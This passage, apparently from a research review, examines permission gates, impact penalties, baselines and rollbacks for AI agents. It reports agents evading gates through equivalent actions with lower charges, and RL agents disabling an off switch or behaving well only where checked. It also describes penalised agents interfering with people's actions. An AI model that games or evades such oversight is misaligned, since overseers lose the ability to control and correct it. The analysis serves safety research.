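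Detecting evasion requires comparing effects instead of counting proposals. Chen's separate tests do this by presenting the same real effect to the gate in two forms, one standard and one altered. An attack succeeds if the altered form receives a lower charge or a less serious classification, or if it runs when the standard form would not. Renaming the customer table therefore counts as a real alternative, because the records survive. A different command that destroys the same records is an evasion if the gate charges less for it, whatever the agent's reason.

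The models also differed in how they used a generous budget. Unlike the two GPT models, DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted the needed table in only two of its five runs with 6,500 units. The gate would have allowed the deletion in the other three runs, but DeepSeek never proposed it.

### An agent trained with the gate in place

Training can turn refusals into an incentive to work around the gate. If a developer rewards an agent for completed tasks, and a refused action brings it no closer to completion, training will favour proposals that the gate allows. Some of these will be safer ways of doing the job. Others will have the same effects as the refused action but a lower measured impact, and the reward for completing the task is the same either way.

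How strongly an agent adapts depends on the learning algorithm, as Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the environment carries out whatever action the agent selects. Langlois and Everitt added a term for interference:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a actually runs in state s when the agent follows the policy π, its rule for choosing actions. A gate that forbids some actions sets their probability to zero and raises the others in proportion. The term depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave in another situation. Langlois and Everitt call a Markov decision process with this term added a *modified-action Markov decision process*.

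They distinguish two ways an agent might avoid interference. It can steer towards states where the gate interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch beforehand. It can also change its immediate choice, or its whole policy, so that it doesn't trigger the gate.

Their main experiment offers the agent a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. The environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose 10% of the time. The last column of the table follows from these rules:

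| Learning algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | reality | completes the task | completes the task | 1.8 |

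Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs, and the differences between algorithms come from how they learn. Q-learning estimates an action's value by adding the reward it brought to the value of the best available next action, assuming that next action will run. When the supervisor replaces exploiting with aborting, the loss of 3 counts against aborting, the action that ran. Exploiting keeps its high estimate, so the agent goes on trying it. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that the policy would select and also ends up ignoring the supervisor.

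Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually ran. It learns that entering reality leads to an abort and chooses the simulation instead, but it does not learn to change the action that causes the abort. Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and keep the versions with the highest total reward, without considering individual steps, so they arrive at a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that ignore supervision arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their failed attempts show the supervisor the flaw in the reward function.

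Two other experiments show that an algorithm which disregards interference from a supervisor also disregards damage to the agent. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the second, the agent can collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

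A developer can partly control this by choosing what the training data record. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it observed the action the agent selected instead of the one that ran. Similarly, a language-model agent's transcript normally contains the proposed tool call followed by the gate's refusal, so training on it would connect the two. Even an algorithm that ignored the supervisor in these experiments could then learn which proposals the gate refuses.

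*Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the agent in Langlois and Everitt's setting selects an action without seeing whether the supervisor will modify it. A language model also makes its first proposal without seeing whether it will be refused. Unlike that agent, though, it has read the refusal by the time it makes its next proposal, so it can adapt within a single task as well as through training.

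It is hard to predict from these experiments how a language model would change if a developer trained it behind a gate. Developers usually train such models with policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more probable. Langlois and Everitt tried an early method of this kind, REINFORCE, in only one small test, where the environment favoured actions that the policy was unlikely to choose. Evolution strategies exploited this and got an average reward of 0.55, compared with −0.46 for the algorithms that ignored it and −0.54 for REINFORCE. The researchers note that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms and leave a precise account to future work.

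Chen and Davidovich and colleagues put their restrictions around models that had already been trained, so their results do not settle the question either. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions, so the risk is not confined to their own examples. A developer could also create the incentive by accident. If a company trained its next model on sessions that succeeded behind a gate, it would be selecting whole runs by their outcome, much as evolution strategies do, and the training examples would include any session that succeeded because the gate wrongly allowed an action.

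Training of this kind could also undermine the guarantee behind Chen's budget. Chen proves that, with high probability, the true charges of all allowed actions total no more than the starting budget. The proof requires the estimated charge to be high enough for every action the agent proposes. One way to set the safety margin is to compare estimates for earlier actions with their true charges, which works if new proposals resemble the old ones. Chen warns that this condition generally fails when the agent's policy depends on the charge, since the agent may then favour actions whose charges the gate underestimates. The margin has to adapt as the agent's behaviour changes, so a developer who trains a new model behind the gate cannot simply keep the margin that worked for the old one.

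## Measuring how large an effect is

Gates and penalties both need a way to tell large effects from small ones. Researchers studying penalties have mostly measured an effect by the options it removes. Moving a chair is a small effect because anyone can move it back, whereas breaking a vase removes every future that includes the vase. Krakovna and colleagues compared three deviation measures based on this idea. One failed in a simple experiment, for a reason that also applies to many permission gates.

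### Three deviation measures

Two of the measures use *reachability*, which expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y from x under the policy π, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant states count as less reachable. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance does not matter, and R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y.

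*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to return from the actual state s to the baseline b:

d_UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

*Relative reachability* is the average, over every state x in the set of possible states S, of how much harder x has become to reach:

d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max[R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0]

*Attainable utility* concerns goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of goals G, each with its own reward function. V_g(s) is the largest discounted total of reward that the agent could collect for goal g from state s, and the measure is the average change in these values:

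d_AU(s; b) = (1/|G|) · Σ_g |V_g(b) − V_g(s)|

The vertical bars make gains in ability count as well as losses, which matters mostly for agents that acquire power or access.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this measure. Their version compares taking an action with doing nothing, then divides the total change by what the agent could achieve for all the goals after doing nothing, so the units of reward cancel out. The goals do not need to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, simulated grids on which an agent moves one square at a time, and found that five randomly generated goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. They attribute this to overlap between the goals. For instance, damaging a factory's machines makes it harder to make almost anything there.

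### A world with five states

Suppose that the company's customer table holds only two records, A and B, and has no backup. The world can then be in five states:

- **Full:** both records exist and billing runs.
- **Paused:** both records exist and billing does not run.
- **Only A:** record B is gone.
- **Only B:** record A is gone.
- **Empty:** both records are gone.

From Full, the agent can pause billing, delete either record or drop the whole table, each in one step. From Paused, it can only resume billing. From Only A or Only B, it can delete the remaining record. It can also stay where it is. Billing runs in every state except Paused.

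In this example, the baseline is Full and γ is 0.9. Attainable utility uses three goals. The first gives 1 unit of reward for each step on which record A exists, the second for each step on which record B exists, and the third for each step on which billing runs. A goal that the agent can satisfy forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Action from Full | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
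|---|---|---|---|
| Pause billing | 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.33 |
| Delete record B | 1 | 0.56 | 3.33 |
| Drop the table | 1 | 0.74 | 6.67 |

Unreachability is 1 for both deletions because the agent can never get back to Full. Relative reachability gives the two deletions different scores. After the agent deletes record B, the reachability of Full falls from 1 to 0, and that of Paused and Only B falls from 0.9 to 0. The other two states are no harder to reach, so the measure is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/5 = 0.56. Dropping the table also puts Only A out of reach, which raises the measure to 0.74. Under attainable utility, deleting record B reduces the attainable value of one of the three goals to zero, and dropping the table does this to two of them. Pausing billing delays one goal by one step.

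Only attainable utility makes the loss of two records twice as large as the loss of one. The difference becomes much greater in a bigger table. Leave billing aside, set γ to 1 and suppose that each of n records either exists or is gone for good. Every deletion halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so after k deletions:

d_RR = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

This is 0.5 for one record, 0.999 for ten and almost 1 for 40,000. Relative reachability therefore penalises deleting one record about half as much as deleting the whole table, but penalises deleting ten almost as much as deleting them all. If the baseline stays fixed, a penalised agent that has to delete ten records anyway would lose almost no further reward by deleting the rest. Attainable utility with one goal per record rises in proportion to k, but only because the designer has specified that every record matters.

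Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, which could correct the imbalance with similar effort from the designer. They also concede that nobody can compute relative reachability exactly outside very small worlds, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other. A table of 40,000 records has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with about 12,000 digits. A practical version would have to use a limited set of representative states.

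### The box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three measures in gridworlds, combining each with three baselines: the world as it was at the start, as it would be if the agent had never acted, and as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes with *tabular Q-learning*, which stores a separate value estimate for each action in each state. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 episodes, and for the last 1,000 the agent followed what it had learned.

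For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance is a score, hidden from the agent, for what the designer wants. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour. This procedure favours every measure, since a designer who had the hidden score in practice would not need an impact penalty.

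In the Box gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it.

Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, no better than an agent with no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. Unreachability failed because neither push is exactly reversible. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the original arrangement. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum of 1 whichever way the agent pushes the box. The penalties are equal for any λ, so the agent takes the shorter route. The other two measures give a larger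 penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

Gridworlds are far simpler than any real workplace, but the result follows from the formula and does not depend on the size of the world. For the same reason, an unreachability penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

### Gates that ask only whether an action can be undone

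Several gates use a rule much like unreachability. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes software that classifies every call as reversible or irreversible and gates only the irreversible ones. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label tools as pure computation, read, write or destructive, and require the agent to get the user's confirmation before any destructive call. If there is no backup, both schemes put deleting one customer record in the same class as deleting 40,000.

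A graded score does not necessarily solve the problem. In Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, an expert writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact reversal scores w, the expert's confidence in it. A reversal that leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores w · (1 − ℓ), where ℓ is a fixed weight for that kind of loss. An irreversible step scores 0. A sequence of steps π gets the score of its weakest step u:

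φ(π) = min over u of φ(u)

The gate refuses anything below 0.80. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert is certain how to cancel a booking and gives the fee a weight of 0.1. One booking then scores 0.9 and passes. Three hundred bookings also score 0.9, even though undoing them would cost 300 fees. Irreversible actions always score 0, so the score doesn't reflect their size either.

Kang and colleagues tested this gate on simulated customer-service tasks with six language models. The gate raised the average task reward in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but most did worse on retail tasks. Task reward does not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

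A gate that ignores the size of an effect makes wrong decisions. If it refuses every irreversible action, it will block the deletion of a single duplicate record. If the user then permits deletions, the gate will also allow the deletion of the whole table. Sending every case to a person works better, provided that the request includes the number of records that would be deleted.

The insensitivity can also give an agent that reacts to the gate an incentive to make broader requests. Suppose an agent has to remove 300 outdated records and each approval takes time. It can ask 300 times, or ask once to delete everything that matches a broad condition. Both kinds of request are in the same class, so the broad command is the easier way to finish the job, but it is also more likely to delete records the company needs.

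Restricting which kinds of command an agent can run leaves a similar gap. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran 9,468 trials in which they gave small language models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. One setting followed the vendors' advice on limited accounts, which cannot drop a table but on most systems can still delete its rows. The limited accounts eliminated the permanent loss of original data on two systems, Valkey and Kafka, but left it almost unchanged on four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. On those four, between a third and a little over half of the loss came from deletions that the researchers had requested in an instruction planted in the data. Kaya and colleagues made this comparison after seeing their first results, so it is exploratory.

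Chen avoids the problem by using an action's class to set its safe default while letting the charge vary within the class. Refunds of $5,000 and $50,000 are both "monetary-high", so the safe default for each is a draft for a person to approve, but the gate charges them differently. Someone has to estimate the losses on which those charges are based. A database gate can make a correction with less work by counting the rows a deletion would match before allowing it. The count does not measure the rows' value, but it distinguishes deleting one record from deleting 40,000.

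### Five classes of reversibility

Asking whether an action can be undone is still useful, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, have worked out the most detailed scheme for doing so. It has five classes:

| Class | When an action belongs to it | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent's user can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
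| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Act only with explicit authorisation |

An action with several effects goes into the highest class that applies, and an unrecognised action counts as R4. Sending a message to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards, because the recipient may have read it.

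Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. MCP tools can carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". The researchers could translate the labels of 481 tools into their own classes. For 118 of these tools, the translated label gave a different class from the one in their registry, higher for 85 and lower for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the gate asks for approval. Some mismatch was unavoidable because the labels cannot mark an action as compensable.

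Other evidence suggests that such labels are a weak basis for a gate. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 MCP tools and found that the labels are common but give only coarse hints. They add that no single scale from reversible to irreversible captures all the information a gate may need. For example, additions to a counter give the same result in any order, but accidentally repeating one changes the total. Deletions can do damage in the wrong order, even though repeating one does no further damage. *L3M* (2026), another design for agent software, at least prevents labels from overstating how easily a tool's effects can be undone. It computes each tool's tier from the classes of its effects and will not start if a tool is declared with a better tier.

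To see how their classes would work at a gate, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 1,209 were benign and 949 contained a planted attack. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of them the researchers could link the result to a particular action. They then counted how often different rules would have stopped to ask for approval:

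| Rule | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about everything except reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility rule stopped 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and required approval only nine more times in the benign runs. However, all 11 depend on the session guard, which treats every call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, since its address can carry stolen information. When the researchers treated web page fetches as ordinary reads, the rule stopped 18 attack actions, the same as the simpler rule. The improvement therefore comes from recognising a way to leak data, and is little evidence that five classes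 are better than two.

Waghmare and Sufi report other limits. They drafted the registry with the help of AI, and when one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched the registry. A replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal or whether a user would have refused. They conclude that reversibility should complement a judgement of severity, not replace it. A single leaked password is a small effect by most counts, but the recipient cannot be made to forget it. The replay also supports keeping both, because the rule that looked only for severe actions missed 20 of the 29.

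The right class also depends on the system around the action. Kaya and colleagues found no permanent losses in 432 trials on Cassandra, a database that by default saves a copy of a table before emptying or dropping it. On Valkey, agents permanently lost original data in 11% of trials, partly because every connection began in the database that held the live data. Waghmare and Sufi found similar differences between browsers when they closed tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored the contents of a plain text box along with the tab, but Safari did not.

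Deleting the old customer table is R4 if no copy exists, and R3 if there is a full backup that only a database administrator can restore. It is R1 only if the agent's user can restore the table without help and no outsider has been affected in the meantime. Even then, restoring an old copy may erase later edits. A gate that checks only the command DROP TABLE cannot determine which class applies.

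### Differences that do not matter

A measure can also be too sensitive. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI, because anything an AI does or fails to do physically changes the whole future. Particles end up in different places, and the differences grow with time. In one of their examples, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice instead of Bob partly because of the breakfast, and Alice wins. The outcome is important, but serving apricots should not count as a high-impact action, since almost anything could have changed the result.

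Lindner and colleagues explain how this affects a penalised agent in a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, where a tiny disturbance soon leads to a very different state. If ordinary actions like moving around set off such changes, every action receives a large penalty, and the agent does best by doing nothing. The designer can lower λ until the agent moves, but the penalty may then be too weak to prevent real harm. A better model of the world makes the problem worse, because the agent can foresee more of the irrelevant consequences. The problem is less serious when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic effects, since an agent can do most jobs without them.

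One remedy is to describe the world coarsely, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of unrelated quantities does. Two possible worlds that agree on the whole list belong to the same cell and count as the same. Armstrong and Levinstein also compare the probabilities of the cells instead of two particular futures. Let X be the event that the AI is turned on, ¬X the event that it stays off, and v a set of values for the chosen quantities. One version of their penalty is then:

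R = max over v of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only quantity measured is the winner of the election, and that the apricots raise Alice's chance from 50% to 50.01%. A single future with apricots and a single future with biscuits may have different winners, which is the largest difference possible, but the probabilities differ by only 0.0001. If the AI rigged the vote, Alice's chance might rise to 99%, a difference of 0.49. Chaos is no longer an obstacle when we compare probabilities, because an effect that nobody can predict leaves them almost unchanged.

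The coarse description is harder to get right. Lindner and colleagues note that chaotic effects can still appear in broad quantities such as the local weather, and that a capable AI may improve its predictions by adopting finer quantities of its own. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Designers who measure large physical quantities therefore still have to decide which effects matter.

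The designer of a gate that compares predicted states faces the same choice. Suppose the agent wants to pause the billing job for one minute while it switches the website to the new database. Billing then creates the same 40,000 invoices slightly later, with different times and perhaps different invoice numbers. Comparing every field would show 40,000 changed rows. The gate would refuse a harmless pause, or someone would have to set its limit so high that it would also allow a change that put wrong amounts on 40,000 invoices. If the gate compares only the amount each customer owes, it finds no change.

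Researchers who test databases and files already simplify states in this way. Waghmare and Sufi checked whether an undo had worked in the version-control system Git by comparing file contents and the current version, ignoring timestamps and some internal logs. Kaya and colleagues identified protected records by their original fields, so an agent that added a currency field as instructed did not appear to have altered them.

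In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that compared probabilities. Chen's gate now comes close to doing this, because its charge reflects the whole range of possible losses instead of one predicted outcome. But loss is a single coarse quantity, so a changed invoice number doesn't affect the charge unless it costs someone money.

Estimating probabilities by simulation adds sampling error. If a gate runs 100 simulations with the action and 100 without it, the measured frequency of an event with a 50% chance will typically differ by about 7 percentage points between the two sets, even if the action has no effect. With 10,000 simulations on each side, the typical difference is 0.7 points. A gate that takes the largest difference over thousands of quantities will nearly always find a big one by chance.

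For a gate, these errors mostly cause wrong decisions, because the agent gets no reward for staying still. But if the gate draws new random numbers for each request, an agent can resubmit a refused action until it gets a low estimate. Chen prevents this by making the gate deterministic, so the same proposal in the same state under the same contract always gets the same charge.

An agent can also exploit details that a coarse comparison leaves out. If the gate compares only what each customer owes, it will not detect overwritten addresses, and invoices will go to the wrong people.

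## Choosing what an effect is compared with

To measure an agent's effect, a safeguard has to compare the result with something. Comparing it with the world as it was before the agent began works well when the agent is the only cause of change. But if staff edit the company's customer table while the agent is moving it, this comparison attributes their edits to the agent too.

### Three baselines

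Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. Write sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the state the world would be in at time t if the agent had acted as it did up to time k and had then done nothing. The baselines are:

- **Starting state:** bₜ = s₀, the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** bₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** bₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

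Software can record the starting state, but the other two baselines are states that never occurred, so someone has to predict what staff, customers and scheduled jobs would have done without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of their gridworlds, so they could make this prediction exactly. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a more complex test environment for side effects, uses a distribution of possible states as its baseline, because chance can lead to many different outcomes even when the agent does nothing.

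"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues define it as taking an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use a world in which the AI was never turned on. Lindner and colleagues point out that these can differ, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, staff might postpone some edits because they know an agent is moving the database. They would postpone them even if the agent sat idle, so only Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline counts the delay as an effect of the agent.

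Turner and colleagues, who introduced stepwise inaction, explain that each baseline rests on a different assumption about the world. The starting-state baseline suits a world that people have already arranged as they want it. The inaction baseline suits one where processes already under way will lead to what people want. Stepwise inaction allows for people continuing to change the world in response to the agent.

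### One morning of the database move

Suppose the agent's morning goes like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent starts work |
| 9:10 | The agent copies 40,000 records to the new database |
| 9:20 | Staff correct 25 addresses in the old table |
| 9:30 | The agent pauses billing |
| 9:40 | The agent switches the website to the new database, without copying the corrections |

The three baselines give different accounts of what the agent has done:

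| Baseline | Differences at 9:30 | Differences at 9:40 in the addresses on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | copied records, paused billing, 25 corrected addresses | none |
| Inaction | copied records, paused billing | 25 |
| Stepwise inaction | paused billing | 25 |

At 9:30, only the starting-state baseline counts the staff's corrections as the agent's impact. At 9:40, it also fails to detect a real mistake, because the website shows the 25 old addresses again, as it did at 9:00. The switch even reduces the agent's measured impact on the website's addresses from 25 differences to none, so a penalised agent would gain by losing the corrections.

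The mistake is visible with the other two baselines, because the website would have shown the corrected addresses if the agent had left it alone. The inaction baseline counts the copied records at every later step, which can give a penalised agent a reason to undo its own work. Stepwise inaction counts them only once, when the agent copies them.

The inaction and stepwise baselines also treat other people's reactions differently. Suppose the agent pauses billing, and at 9:35 a colleague notices and emails customers to say their invoices will be late. Nobody would have sent that email without the agent, so the inaction baseline attributes it to the agent from then on. When the agent chooses at 9:40 whether to switch the website, the stepwise baseline does not attribute the email to it, because the email exists either way. A safeguard that uses the stepwise baseline therefore has to predict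 such reactions when the agent pauses billing, or it will never count them.

### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to test whether a penalty makes an agent interfere with people. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, moving one square after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, the person eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses nothing for moving. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether it leaves the sushi alone or steps onto the belt and knocks the dish off, so the task itself gives it no reason to touch the dish.

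With the starting-state baseline, agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it left the dish alone most of the time, so the penalty caused the harm here. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it exists. The penalty counts this as lost reachability even though the agent didn't cause it, and the agent can avoid the loss by taking the dish before the person eats it.

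All the penalties led to close to the best possible score with the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. Both baselines include the person eating the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

The unreachability penalty avoided interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum of 1 and did not influence the agent's choices. The result did not hold in an earlier version of the experiment, where an agent penalized for making the starting state unreachable took the sushi off the belt even though it received no reward for doing so (Krakovna 2018, *AI Safety*).

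Turner and colleagues found the same effect in a gridworld where a pallet moves towards a person. They compared seven agents, and only the one with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. That agent used the same attainable-utility penalty as their main agent, so the baseline caused the blocking. They add that this baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands.

A penalty for changes from the starting state rewards an agent for stopping people from making irreversible changes. Naiff and Goel leave this starting-state baseline out of their review because it would require the agent to keep the world from changing at all. The two alternatives are also flawed, since both assume that doing nothing is safe. In addition, with the inaction baseline, some agents in another of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments rescued a vase and then let it break.

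### Gates that compare snapshots

The starting-state baseline is still attractive to someone building a gate because it needs no predictions. The gate saves a copy of the data, called a *snapshot*, before the agent begins. Later it compares the snapshot with the current data and penalizes the agent for every difference.

Suppose the gate refuses further changes once 100 rows differ from the snapshot. If the agent has changed 40 rows and staff have changed 80 others, the gate counts 120 and refuses the agent's next action. It would have allowed the same action if staff had changed only a few rows.

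This decision is wrong, and it can happen whatever the agent's goals are. But the incentive from the sushi experiment could also return in a weaker form. Other people's changes count toward the agent's limit, so an agent close to the limit has a reason to prevent them. If it replans after refusals, it may find that it is refused less often when it first locks the table so that nobody else can edit it.

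One solution is to start both sides of the comparison from the present, as Chen's gate does when it compares the proposed action with its safe default. The staff's earlier edits are part of both futures, so they do not affect the penalty. This is close to the stepwise inaction baseline, except that the default may be a small action, such as writing a log entry, rather than doing nothing.

Another solution is to keep the snapshot but prevent anyone else from changing the data during the comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, do this in a system called EffectMatch. Suppose an application has approved one change, marking invoice 4711 as paid. EffectMatch then takes these steps on a PostgreSQL database:

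1. It locks the relevant tables and reads their contents.
2. It runs the agent's command in a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can still cancel as a whole.
3. It collects every change the command made, including changes by automatic rules inside the database.
4. It compares those changes with the approved one. If they match, it makes them permanent. Otherwise it cancels them all.

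If an automatic rule also adds a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch cancels both the notification and the payment status. Because the lock keeps anyone else from acting in the meantime, any difference EffectMatch finds comes from the agent's command. The snapshot is therefore also the state the tables would have been in without the command, so the starting-state and stepwise baselines are the same. In simulated tests on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs in which the researchers had introduced an unapproved result, such as a missing or altered change.

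With the lock, the gate also makes other people wait. That hardly matters for a command that takes a fraction of a second. But *Cassette-Editor* (2026), a video editor that people share with an agent, keeps the lock in place until the agent's run ends or pauses, and until then it refuses the user's own edits and even the undo command. If the company locked its customer table for the whole move, staff could not correct the 25 addresses until the agent had finished. The designer would then have built in the kind of interference that the sushi agent's reward encouraged.

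A gate can avoid both locks and predictions by recording who made each change and counting only the agent's own. This works for direct changes but misses indirect ones. At 9:40, the agent changes the setting that determines which database the website uses. A log of the agent's changes would contain one harmless-looking entry, although 25 customers' addresses on the website are now wrong.

### Rolling back to a snapshot

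Designers also use snapshots to undo mistakes. A gate may allow a risky action because it can restore the earlier state if something goes wrong. In the five-class scheme of Waghmare and Sufi, an action that the user can reverse exactly requires only a notification afterwards. But restoring a snapshot also erases any improvements other people have made since it was taken.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, someone else sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit in one of three ways. They could restore the whole file from a saved copy, restore it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, or use a *three-way merge*. A merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only what the agent changed. The researchers used four versions of the file, which differed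 in character set and line endings, in each of four scenarios. With three recovery methods, this made 48 observations:

| Scenario | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | original restored | original restored | original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | later edit erased | later edit kept, agent's edit remains | later edit kept, agent's edit removed |
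| Later edit to the same line | later edit erased | later edit kept, agent's edit remains | later edit kept, agent's edit remains |
| No saved copy available | agent's edit withheld | agent's edit withheld | agent's edit withheld |

The result in every cell was the same for all four files. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work whenever there was any. The cautious method never erased that work, but it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix. Only the merge could both remove the mistake and keep the later work, and only when the two edits did not overlap.

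The experiment shows that a restoration can meet its own standard for success and still destroy a later edit. It cannot show how often such losses happen in practice, because the four files are too similar to count as independent tests. It also cannot show what happens when two people write at once, because the later edit was always complete before recovery began.

In one database test, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the researchers then undid the agent's action by dropping the table. The database looked as it had before the agent acted, but the colleague's row was gone. A test that only compared the result with the starting state would have reported a perfect recovery. When the researchers added a check for rows added later, the software left the table in place.

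In Git, undoing the latest saved change can even affect the wrong person. After an agent saved a change and a contributor saved another, the undo command removed the contributor's change from the project's current history and left the agent's there. (The contributor's file did remain on disk.)

Users want an undo to do something closer to one of the counterfactual baselines. *Baseline* (2025), a design for tracking changes to data (its title is unrelated to impact measures), describes *selective undo* as producing what would have happened if one past operation had never occurred but all the later ones had. If someone has since overwritten the value that the operation wrote, the undo should do nothing. Waghmare and Sufi got this behaviour from a database by restoring the old value only if the row still contained the agent's value. This preserved later edits to the same row and to other rows.

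Selective undo is harder when later work depends on the operation. Suppose the agent's move goes wrong and the company wants to undo it at noon, but customers have been updating their details in the new database since 9:40. Undoing the copy would remove the records they updated, so someone has to copy those updates back to the old table first. Restoring the 9:00 snapshot would be quicker, but would lose every correction and update made after 9:00.

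This harm can occur even when the agent has no incentive to interfere. The sushi agent took the dish because doing so reduced its penalty, whereas a rollback erases a colleague's work because its designer treated the snapshot as the safe state. The person affected loses just as much. The loss grows with the number of edits people make between the snapshot and the rollback. If staff make 25 corrections an hour, a rollback after three hours erases 75. An action that was easy to reverse when the gate allowed it can therefore become hard to reverse while the agent is still working.

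### Approvals that go out of date

The world can also change between a gate's decision and the agent's action, so the agent may act in a different state from the one the gate examined. An impact penalty does not have this problem, because it is calculated from the state the agent actually reaches.

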